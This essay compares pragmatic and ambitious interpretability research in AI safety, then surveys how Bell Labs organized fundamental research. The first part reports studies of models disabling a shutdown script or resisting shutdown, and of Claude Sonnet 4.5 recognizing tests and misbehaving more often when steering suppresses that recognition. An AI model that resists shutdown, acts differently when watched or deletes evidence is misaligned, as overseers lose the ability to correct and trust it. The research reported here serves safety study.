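The new approach starts from what the team calls a North Star, an intermediate goal on the way to safe advanced AI. One example is to stop models from acting differently when people test them. Researchers can't yet study the future models that matter most, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. In this example, they could take a current model that behaves well because it recognizes a test and try to suppress that recognition. They should first ask whether success would convince them that they had come closer to the goal, and choose a different task if it wouldn't.

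They try the simplest methods first. In one study, the team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it it would be shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied. They stopped there, without looking inside the network. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could only guess at the reason, because it had no access to those models' internals.

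The approach also has room for curiosity. Researchers can explore a setting that resembles future systems for a fixed period, then look for a proxy task to check what they think they have learned. The task can be as modest as predicting how a certain change inside the network will affect its behavior, and it doesn't need to be useful in itself. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a research direction is working. Anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task should set a second deadline and not extend it again.

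### Sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it bases much of its argument on that experience. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A single number in the list is hard to interpret, because the network spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

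activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary might hold 16,000 features, of which perhaps 50 are active at any one word. In a common version, training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is small when the sum closely matches the original activations. The second term, in which no f can be negative, penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse match. If this works, a researcher can look at the passages that activate a feature and recognize what it stands for, such as legal language or a particular city.

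The team found designs that lowered the error for a given number of active features, but it couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. A perfect match would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

Results on practical tasks were clearer. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from those in the training data. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the raw activations. They had expected a detector built on interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, but it did worse. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods under conditions where they thought features might help, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and the autoencoders didn't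 consistently do better. Sparse autoencoders had also seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. Engels later co-wrote DeepMind's post, so the two sources are not fully independent, but he did this research at MIT.

In most of these tests, the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labeled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders have done better at finding things that nobody had thought to label. Two researchers supervised by the DeepMind team were using them to study why models make up facts, and came across features that seemed to be active when a model had information about the person or thing in the text. By strengthening these features, they could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined to give one, or decline a question it could otherwise have answered. Google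 DeepMind concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful for discovery but did not justify the effort the field was putting into them. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but results from one technique are much weaker evidence about whether reverse-engineering could succeed with another.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of success came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, but it said in more than 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test, so the good behavior might not have carried over to real work.

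Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains how researchers investigated this. They recorded the model's activations after a sentence stating that the assistant was an AI undergoing testing, and again after one stating that it was having a conversation with a user. The difference between the two lists gave them a direction, v, that roughly represented being in a test. While the model worked through the scenarios, they subtracted a multiple of it:

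new activations = old activations − c × v

If c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The researchers also tried directions from other pairs of sentences and from a sparse autoencoder.

Every direction tested made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, it misbehaved in 1–5% of the scenarios or in none, but with the most effective ones it misbehaved in 8–9%. Subtracting ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehavior, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any interference.

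Google DeepMind overstates the result when it describes this as a case in which interpretability researchers fixed a broken ability to evaluate a model. The 8% figure is the highest result from many directions on one set of scenarios, so it can't be treated as the model's true rate of misbehavior. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to only one or a few bad actions, and in a set about financial crime it led to none. Anthropic saw this as a good sign about the model, but warned that the interference might have damaged the model's reasoning. It also could not rule out that some of the directions mixed the idea of a test with the idea of ethical behavior.

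The audit is also weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than DeepMind's post suggests. The post points out that, despite years of work, sparse autoencoders did not beat a direction from a single pair of sentences. But in a second experiment, with another model as the auditor, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behavior. One came from a pair of sentences, and the other was a sparse autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content. Getting a direction from a pair of sentences takes less work and did about as well, which is a good reason to try it first.

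According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began the audit by wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use, rather than by choosing a proxy task. Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful as a final check but is wary of relying on them during the research. DeepMind's team thinks he can work this way because his group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models. That may be true, but DeepMind's best example is still one of curiosity about an urgent practical problem.

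### The case for full understanding

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug with print statements, which each reveal a little but can add up to a misleading picture. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run and often shows that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks full understanding matters most when a model's behavior fits more than one explanation, as it would if the model were scheming.

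He also expects future systems to look very different from today's. Developers who know only that an alignment method has worked so far may get no warning before a change breaks it. They have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it if they know why it works.

Gao's evidence of progress concerns circuits, the sets of parts within a network that together produce one behavior. In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should answer "Mary". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it still left other parts of the network unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar difficulty with about six channels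 and neurons. The team checks such a circuit by replacing all activity outside it with average values and testing whether the model still produces the behavior.

The comparison makes the newer work look better than it should, as Gao partly concedes in a footnote, because the 2022 researchers took apart an existing model while his team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret. He guesses that the technique could extend to existing models. He also reports that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers can devise. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

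The first person to comment on Gao's post argued that the goal was probably unattainable, because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than a human mind can hold. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, since being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Researchers could settle for less certain answers, but the commenter saw little reason to call that work ambitious rather than pragmatic. Even those answers are hard to get, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its function. The commenter still wanted much of this research to continue, since it might produce new tools and apply to very different systems.

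Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible and defends pursuing it as a big bet with a big payoff. He could also aim for less without giving up on theory. Carnot found the limit on the efficiency of every heat engine without tracking individual molecules of steam, and a theory of how networks generalize might likewise leave out most details of any particular network. The commenter's argument is strong against seeking a complete description of a network, but it doesn't apply to a theory of that kind.

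### Would Newton have passed the check?

In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind DeepMind's change of direction. He argued that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He offered what he called a provocative version of the claim, that for the greatest breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change" in advance. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had come up with them.

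This is a good argument against making every researcher predict the effects of her work. But Newton and Darwin, like Maxwell in Flexner's essay, are successes chosen in hindsight. And Carnot and Pasteur made fundamental discoveries while working on practical problems, Carnot on how to get more work out of coal and Pasteur on why alcohol was going sour.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), by David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, recalls how Galileo built a better telescope with glass from spectacle makers near Venice. He showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader replied that Galileo was hardly idle, because he had long been struggling with the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage about the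 debate over whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Galileo still had no practical use in view, so the story supports keeping some research like Bohr's. It also suggests that curiosity works best when someone has already chosen an important question.

Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered Ngo in the comments. Shah thinks that almost all progress comes from modest improvements, and that methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe. He also pointed out that much of what Ngo dismisses as engineering is what most people call science. Ngo replied that such methods may reduce risk, but only if people get lucky, and that they can also do harm. He wants research that would let people know beforehand that a system is safe. Shah countered that almost any action might backfire, and said he expects this work to reduce risk substantially on balance.

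Shah and Ngo disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If many partial safeguards together provide enough protection, Shah's approach is sensible and waiting for a breakthrough is wasteful. If the safeguards all fail together once models become capable enough, Ngo is right that someone has to work on the underlying problem.

Another commenter objected that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous, and so hesitated to tell more people to follow it. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thought, and that the field put this goal aside when it began to pursue measurable performance.

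Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and that some of the field should do it. It is arguing only about what the next researcher should do, which depends on what everyone else is doing. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff were working on pragmatic interpretability. The DeepMind team says it is hard to tell whether too many people are pursuing reverse-engineering.

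### The proposed synthesis

*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this debate as a repeat of the older one about basic and applied science, and adopts Stokes's answer, use-inspired basic research. Ideally, this research would produce solutions that carry over to new situations, and people would know where each one should work. The paper argues that researchers on both sides would innovate faster if they moved toward such research.

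In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a pragmatic researcher who took this advice would continue after the measurement was finished, to find out why several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but only some of them changed how it behaved. Anthropic suggests that some may affect whether the model mentions a test and others whether it recognizes one. Knowing which directions do which would help auditors decide which to trust in the next model. A researcher who studies circuits would apply the advice earlier, when she chooses what to explain. She could study how a network distinguishes a test from real work, even if she had to begin with a small network, instead of studying a convenient behavior such as completing a sentence with the right name.

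Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, makes a similar recommendation in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He compares doing without deep theories of AI to structural engineering without models of wind shear. But he also wants researchers to analyze problems that matter, not just toy problems in the hope that someone else will find a use for the method.

### Judging research by what people can do with it

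Anyone who accepts the synthesis still has to decide whether a project has succeeded. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability partly by the decisions it makes possible. It defines research as actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward some goal outside interpretability. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without those insights.

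They rate research on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how well someone has tested whether the action works (validation). Concreteness ranges from a vague remark about helping safety to detailed instructions. They also want researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones such as prompting and further training, which often do better at steering models. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on this subject, at least one reviewer described the paper as insufficiently actionable.

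Orgad and colleagues don't want every project to meet this standard. In one of their examples, researchers proposed in 2021 that certain layers of a language model work like a memory in which the model looks up information. They recommended no particular action, so their work would have scored low on both scales. Others later built on the idea to edit individual facts in a model without retraining it. Reviewers who insisted on a high score in 2021 might have rejected the research that made these later methods possible.

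Another danger is that researchers will care more about the score than about what they learn. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, warns that researchers can focus on improving the chosen metric and neglect to ask what they have learned about the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a related point about pragmatists "claiming success on easy proxies while avoiding harder questions about generalization". Google DeepMind recognizes the problem and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they should lie. The detector would do very well on a test of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

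Measures of understanding can mislead in the same way. Researchers spent years improving the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that this may be a poor guide to the tasks they cared about. A circuit might also pass Gao's tests while the researcher misunderstands what it does. Predictions about cases that the researcher did not use to develop her explanation are a better safeguard than either kind of score. If she thinks she knows why one direction changes Sonnet's behavior and another doesn't, she should be able to predict which will work on a different model.

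The synthesis settles part of the dispute, because researchers can care about safety and also want an explanation, and a quick practical success can start a deeper project. DeepMind's team already accepts understanding as a proxy task, and Gao already wants frequent feedback from experiments, so neither would have to change much to work this way.

Pasteur's quadrant doesn't settle how much understanding is enough, or how long to pursue it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six approaches to interpretability, including the pragmatic and the ambitious ones, and finds none that is best for every purpose. It leaves open how the field should divide its people and money among them, and does not treat this as a purely technical question. Two weeks may be enough to learn that subtracting a direction changes a model's behavior, but explaining why could take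 years, and for much of that time a manager would have little evidence of whether the project was close to an answer or stuck.

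## How did Bell Labs join fundamental research to the telephone system?

For decades, managers at Bell Telephone Laboratories paid for research without knowing how close it was to an answer, or whether the answer would be useful. They could do this largely because of the lab's owners, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, which set up Bell Labs in 1925 and owned it jointly. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T's operating companies controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the American market for such equipment. Together these companies formed the Bell System.

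### A monopoly with problems to solve

Regulators let AT&T charge telephone customers enough to cover its costs, including research, and earn an approved profit. AT&T also had hardly any competitors in the telephone business who could profit from its results, which removed much of the reason Nelson and Arrow gave for companies underinvesting in research.

The physicist Mervin Kelly became director of research in 1936 and president of Bell Labs in 1951. Pierce (1975), in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, says the laboratory had stable support in Kelly's time because AT&T sold a service, whereas a manufacturer's sales rise and fall with its markets. Still, Kelly twice offered his resignation to AT&T's president because he thought important work was short of funds, and he got the funds both times.

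One hard problem in running the network was that a long-distance call had to pass through many amplifiers, and each one distorted the voice a little more. In 1927 the engineer Harold Black realized that he could cancel the distortion by subtracting a small part of an amplifier's output from its input. His first equations grew into a general theory of feedback control. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, wrote in the Bell Laboratories Record (1950) that the company needed the technology before it could offer a service, but that "the service idea comes before the technology".

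Some problems led further from telephones. Clinton Davisson's assigned research came out of a patent dispute over vacuum tubes, but he persuaded his managers to let him pursue his curiosity about electrons. In 1927 he showed that electrons can behave as waves, which won him a Nobel Prize ten years later. Karl Jansky was looking for the sources of static on transatlantic radio calls when he found that some of it came from interstellar space. The discovery began radio astronomy, but managers barred him from pursuing it because it lay outside the company's business, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*.

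### Kelly's organization

Kelly divided the technical work into three parts.

| Part | What its staff did | How they planned the work |
|---|---|---|
| Research and fundamental development | Found new knowledge, materials and methods, and learned enough about new devices for engineers to design with them | Without a schedule |
| Systems engineering | Studied the network and the latest research, then chose which new systems to develop | By setting technical and economic goals for each system |
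| Specific development | Designed and tested equipment for Western Electric to make | On a detailed program that followed the systems engineers' plan |

About 10% of the scientific and technical staff were systems engineers. Kelly drew them from research, development and telephone operations, so together they knew what the network needed and what the scientists could offer. When a need went beyond existing knowledge, it became a research question. For example, before Bell Labs began developing the Nike antiaircraft missile, a study found that engineers knew enough to build everything except one part of the radar. Researchers worked on that part, and full development started only after they succeeded. Kelly had seen other military projects mix research with development to save time, and Pierce quotes him as saying that those projects lost time.

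In a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society, Kelly said that the best industrial researchers needed "freedoms that are equivalent to those of the research man in the university". He also thought they should stay out of development, because it would make them lose touch with their fields and many would stop producing good research. He therefore gave research its own managers but kept it in the same building as development and systems engineering. He staffed fundamental development partly with researchers who preferred engineering, and they could bring ideas from research with them. From 1943 he planned branch laboratories at Western Electric's factories, where Bell's engineers could finish a design beside the people who would make it.

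Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, drew on laboratory records, letters and conversations with Bell's scientists and found that managers seldom told a researcher what to study. They shaped the research mainly through hiring. Bell Labs employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, but it hired more physicists when their field began to look promising for communications. A scientist who moved into a new subject could usually continue for a while. If colleagues saw no value in the work for science or telephones, managers would eventually ask the scientist to return to the company's interests or leave.

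James Fisk, who succeeded Kelly as president, said there was "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". That was much easier to believe at Bell Labs because it had already chosen its scientists for their relevance to the business. In 1954, *Business Week* called the scientists' freedom partly illusory because Bell Labs picked people who would do what it wanted without being told. In Stokes's terms, considerations of use guided the choice of fields and people, and scientists then chose their questions mostly by what they hoped to understand.

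### The amplifier that did not work

In the 1930s the telephone network ran on vacuum tubes and relays. A tube amplified weak signals using electrons from a hot filament, so it used a lot of power and eventually burned out. Relays, the switches that connected calls, had moving parts and were expensive to maintain. Kelly had spent years working on tubes, and his group had extended the life of telephone amplifier tubes from 1,000 hours to 80,000. He hoped to replace relays with switches made from semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity less well than metals do.

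Bell's engineers already used semiconductors in rectifiers, which let current through in only one direction, but they made them by recipe. They took the copper for some rectifiers from one mine because it worked best, and Kelly admitted that nobody knew why. Theory was not yet much help, since as late as 1938 the best version of the leading theory predicted that current would flow in the wrong direction.

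Kelly began hiring young physicists who knew quantum mechanics, and in 1938 he let a few of them choose their own problems within the field. He told his superiors in 1940 that such work would not "bring immediate results applicable to our business", but might matter a great deal later. During the war, researchers at Bell Labs and Purdue University learned to make very pure silicon and germanium for radar, and to add precise trace amounts of other elements.

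In July 1945 Kelly made solid-state physics the main subject of physical research. William Shockley, a theorist, and S. O. Morgan led the new group, which had about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists. Probably fewer than half worked on semiconductors. Those who did included the theorist John Bardeen, the experimenters Walter Brattain and Gerald Pearson, a physical chemist, and an expert on circuits. They could also get help from Bell's metallurgists.

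Shockley wanted to make a semiconductor amplifier. But Nelson found that the early reports described the group's purpose as advancing knowledge about semiconductors and did not mention amplifiers. The company expected the research to lead to some useful device, perhaps a better rectifier, and did not need to know which. Several of the scientists had little interest in devices.

Shockley's first design relied on the field effect. A voltage on a metal plate close to a thin piece of semiconductor should draw extra electrons into the semiconductor. With more electrons free to move, it should carry more current. A weak signal on the plate would then control a strong current in the semiconductor, and Shockley calculated that this would amplify the signal. When the group tried it, the current sometimes changed in the wrong direction, and when it changed in the right direction, the change was about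 a thousandth of what theory predicted.

Bardeen asked why the amplifier had failed, though a group that wanted only a working device might have moved on to another design. He proposed that the extra electrons were stuck at the surface, where they could not carry current. Other physicists, including Shockley, had already suggested that such surface states might exist, but nobody had seen how much they mattered in semiconductors. Bardeen's theory explained the failure and improved physicists' understanding of rectifiers. The group then experimented on surfaces, partly to test the theory and partly to find a way around the trapped charge. This was use-inspired basic research, like Pasteur's work on fermentation, because the same experiments could settle a question in physics and help make the amplifier work.

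In December 1947, during these experiments, Bardeen and Brattain placed two metal contacts very close together on a piece of germanium. When they connected a battery to one contact, the current through the other increased, and the device amplified, though not in the way anyone had planned.

Germanium contains two kinds of moving charge, electrons and holes. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it moves through the crystal as if it were a positive charge. In n-type germanium, electrons far outnumber holes, and in p-type the reverse is true. Physicists knew that both kinds were always present, but they had ignored the scarcer one. The natural explanation for the new device was that the first contact put holes into n-type germanium and the second collected them, so the device depended on the scarcer kind of charge.

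Bell Labs now had an amplifier, and a company that cared only about use could have ended its research there. Shockley went on to work out a theory of how both kinds of charge move. It led him to a better design, the junction transistor, with a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers. A small change in voltage at the middle layer controls a larger flow of electrons through it. Nelson wrote that "essentially the theory was the invention." The first transistor was partly an accident, but Shockley predicted the junction transistor on paper before anyone built a good one.

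This sequence partly fits the linear model, because the junction transistor followed from new theory. But researchers developed that theory while trying to explain an unexpected device, which had come from their attempts to explain why an earlier one failed. Kelly often talked like Bush and called basic research the foundation of all technical progress, but his laboratory's most famous result had a more complicated history.

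### From one transistor to millions

Bell Labs announced the first transistor in the summer of 1948. Early ones were handmade, and their performance could change if someone slammed a door. One manager recalled that in 1949 the transistor seemed like "another one of those crummy jobs", with a lot of overtime.

Kelly gave the development of the transistor to a new group under Jack Morton and left Shockley's group to its research. Most questions were now practical, such as which applications would be profitable, how to make transistors behave alike, and how to lower their cost. By 1950 more people were developing transistors than researching them, and Bell Labs eventually spent more on development than it had on the original project. Understanding still mattered when it removed an obstacle. Junction transistors needed extremely pure and regular crystals, so Gordon Teal and John Little worked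 out how to pull a single crystal from molten germanium, and William Pfann invented a way to remove impurities by melting one narrow zone at a time.

The first reliable junction transistor is conventionally dated to 1951. Around 1960, Americans still spent about twice as much on vacuum tubes as on transistors, and competition from transistors had led to better tubes. Kelly's original goal, an electronic telephone exchange, took longest. AT&T opened its first large one in 1965, almost thirty years after Kelly had started hiring physicists, and it still used small magnetic switches to connect the calls.

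### Shannon's theory

The mathematician Claude Shannon worked with much less direction. He joined Bell Labs in 1941 and did wartime work on secret codes and on aiming antiaircraft guns, while developing a general theory of communication that no manager had assigned him. He published the theory in 1948 in the company's technical journal. It built on the work of two Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, who had studied the limits of telegraph and telephone lines in the 1920s.

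He measured information in bits, each of which is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send bits with as few errors as they like. For a channel with random noise of a common kind:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

A telephone line that carries a range of 3,000 hertz, with a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second. No method can reliably send data faster on that line. Carnot found a similar kind of limit for heat engines. Engineers could use the capacity limit to calculate how much improvement was left, but not how to achieve it, and they needed more than forty years to find practical codes that came close.

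Shannon said later that he had always followed his interests without much thought for their value. His work easily meets the Pasteur's quadrant criterion of seeking fundamental understanding, but perhaps not that of being inspired by use, because he might well have studied the same mathematics even if nobody had needed better telephones. Bell Labs still benefited from employing him. Systems engineers probably would not have known to ask for a theory like his.

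### What the famous cases leave out

Most people at Bell Labs did not work in research. Nelson reported a staff of about 11,000, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. About 85% of those professionals developed equipment for the telephone system or the military, and only about 500 worked in research. The stories about Shockley and Shannon therefore describe only a small part of the organization.

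Much of the work also came to nothing. A federal investigation in the 1930s found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them. In the 1960s and 1970s Bell Labs spent years developing a video telephone that few customers wanted and hollow metal pipes to carry long-distance calls, which optical fiber made unnecessary. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025) quotes Jon Gertner, who wrote a history of the laboratory, on how the odds of making something new and popular "have always tilted toward failure". Nobody seems to have compared the successes with a full list of the projects that failed, so Bell's record doesn't show what share of its fundamental research proved useful.

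Working closely with the telephone network could also mislead people. A telephone exchange held a line open for the whole call. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, proposed packet switching, in which a network cuts messages into small addressed blocks that travel separately over shared lines. AT&T's managers told him it would not work, and the company later turned down a chance to take over the government network that used it successfully. Their expertise in telephone calls is probably one reason the managers misjudged a system designed on different principles. They also had little reason to help replace a network their company owned.

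### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. It argued that the Bell System was shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. The Defense Department lobbied hard against a break-up because it relied on Bell for military work. In a 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to license all its existing patents without royalties and to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

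The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications, where Bell was not selling anything. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies and found a lasting increase in innovation that built on Bell's, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 version of the study found that other companies' patents cited Bell's 17% more often in the first five years. The increase was 32% for start-ups and individual inventors and about 6% for large, old companies.

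Patent citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, but the difference between industries makes sense. A company that used Bell's patents to build a better telephone still had nobody to sell it to, since the operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. The results suggest that much useful knowledge held by Bell had gone unused because Bell had no use for it and outsiders could not easily get a license. This is a weakness of a laboratory that serves one network, and the government had to force the company to correct it.

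In 1952, while the lawsuit was pending, AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms, and it held symposia to teach other companies how to make the devices. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, by Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, found that use of the transistor then spread dramatically, and that both the licenses and the teaching played important roles. It also found that a later cut in royalties brought no further increase. Apparently, companies cared more about getting a license on predictable terms than about its exact price.

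The decree also turned Bell Labs researchers more toward telecommunications, the only business left to the company, and they could build computers only for the telephone system. Other companies took the lead in electronics. Shockley left in 1955 to start a company in California, and some of his employees soon left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. In 1958 and 1959 engineers at Fairchild and Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. A start-up could make scientists rich, while those at Bell signed their patent rights over to the company and could not hope to own much of it.

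### After the break-up

Bell Labs nevertheless remained one of the best laboratories in the world for another generation. Its researchers helped create the laser, the communications satellite and the Unix operating system. Research on optical communication began around 1960 but led to national fiber-optic lines only in the 1980s. AT&T could fund research for that long because it expected to still be running the network when the work was finished.

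That expectation ended in 1984, when another antitrust settlement split off the local telephone business into seven regional companies. About 3,000 of the 22,000 people at Bell Labs left for a new laboratory that served those companies. The rest stayed with AT&T, which now had to compete for customers.

Accounts differ on what happened to Bell Labs' research funding after AT&T's break-up. Douglas Osheroff, who did Nobel-winning research at Bell Labs, said that the operating companies had paid for basic research and that this funding disappeared with the break-up (Corneliussen, 2013, *Is legendary Bell Labs the US’s “gold standard for innovation”?*). Invention & Technology reports that the budget and staff kept growing under AT&T's protection. Both could be right if the total grew while the part that nobody had to justify shrank. Arno Penzias, the head of research and a Nobel laureate, kept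 the old approach until 1990, then reorganized Bell Labs around nearer-term business needs. Robert Dynes, an expert on superconductivity who left for a university, said that good research had once been enough, but that the important measure was now its relevance to the company.

### Why did it work?

People have used Bell Labs to argue for monopoly, for strong managers, for hiring brilliant people and leaving them alone, and for keeping scientists near practical problems. It is hard to tell which of these explains its success, because Bell had all four at once and is only a single case.

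Money cannot have been enough to make Bell Labs exceptional. Around 1930 AT&T already had its near-monopoly and great wealth, but Bell Labs did not stand out from the laboratories of General Electric, DuPont and RCA. The decline of Bell Labs after AT&T's breakup in 1984 is better evidence that secure money was necessary. Charles Shank, who left after AT&T closed the laboratory he headed, thought a stable, long-term commitment of resources mattered most. But Osheroff pointed out that companies such as General Motors also came to doubt that their laboratories gave them an advantage. General Motors had not been broken up, so some of Bell Labs' decline would probably have happened anyway.

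Bell Labs' researchers were exceptional, and Kelly hired many of them when few other employers wanted physicists. According to one historian, American industry had only four research openings for physicists in 1937. Nelson noted that Bell's salaries were not especially high, and thought scientists came for the freedom. After the war Bell had to compete for scientists, and it could lose them because of bad management as well as better pay elsewhere. PBS (1999) faults Kelly for ignoring warnings that Bardeen was frustrated with Shockley. Bardeen left for the University of Illinois in 1951 and later won a second Nobel Prize for explaining superconductivity.

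Kelly's management was therefore uneven, but the arrangement depended heavily on having someone like him, because its formal structure could not keep research connected to the rest of the company under weak leaders. Pierce, who admired Kelly, warned that under such leaders researchers would drift away from the company's purpose, other departments would ignore them, and systems engineers would lose touch with both research and the network.

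The transistor offers the best comparisons. Purdue had excellent germanium and physicists who might have made a transistor, and many people in the field already had the idea of a semiconductor amplifier. Nelson thought Bell's advantage was that at least one member of its group badly wanted a device, and that working for a telephone company attracted and encouraged such people. In 1948 Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working for a Westinghouse subsidiary near Paris, independently built an amplifier much like Bell's first one, without Bell's monopoly, its thousands of employees or Kelly. But the French effort faded within a few years, while Bell Labs had a development group, a manufacturer and a telephone network that could use the result. Closeness to the network therefore explains what happened to the transistor after 1947 better than it explains the discovery.

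## Could an AI safety team work as Bell Labs did?

Bell's researchers worked close to the telephone network, and safety researchers at a frontier lab work about as close to the models they study. *The Next Bell Labs*, an essay on reviving corporate research, argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the most plausible hosts for a laboratory as broad as Bell's, because they have the money and computing power for research that takes a decade. But it concedes that AT&T was a monopoly with regulated returns, while the AI companies "live or die by market competition and investor sentiment".

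| | Bell Labs around 1950 | A safety team at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Telephone customers, at rates that regulators approved | Investors and the company's customers |
| For how long | As long as AT&T expected to run the network | Until executives next divide up the budget |
| Where problems come from | Faults and limits of the network | Models that misbehave, and guesses about future models |
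| Access to the system | The whole network and the factories that supplied it | The company's own models, but not its rivals' |
| Who adopts results | Western Electric and the operating companies | The people who train and run the company's models |
| Freedom to publish | Wide, with patents to protect inventions | Up to the company, which may fear helping rivals or attackers |
| Competitors | Hardly any | Several, with similar products |

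Competition affects most of the other rows. Bell could print Shannon's theory in its own journal because no rival telephone company stood to gain much from it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that AI companies have more to lose, because the same result can make a competitor's model both safer and more capable. They found 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, which also makes products more useful, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which is fairly safe to publish. Only one was about deliberately building models that misbehave to test safety methods on them. None was about AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developer. The companies may have done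 more of this work without publishing it, but the pattern is consistent with favoring research that helps their products or reputations.

### How much do the companies spend on safety?

The share of staff who work on safety is hard to estimate. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people work on safety across the whole industry, counting staff who adjust models for release but not those who work on interpretability. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had more than 5,000 employees when it went public in November 2026. Even if all 500 worked at Anthropic, they would be only about a tenth of its staff.

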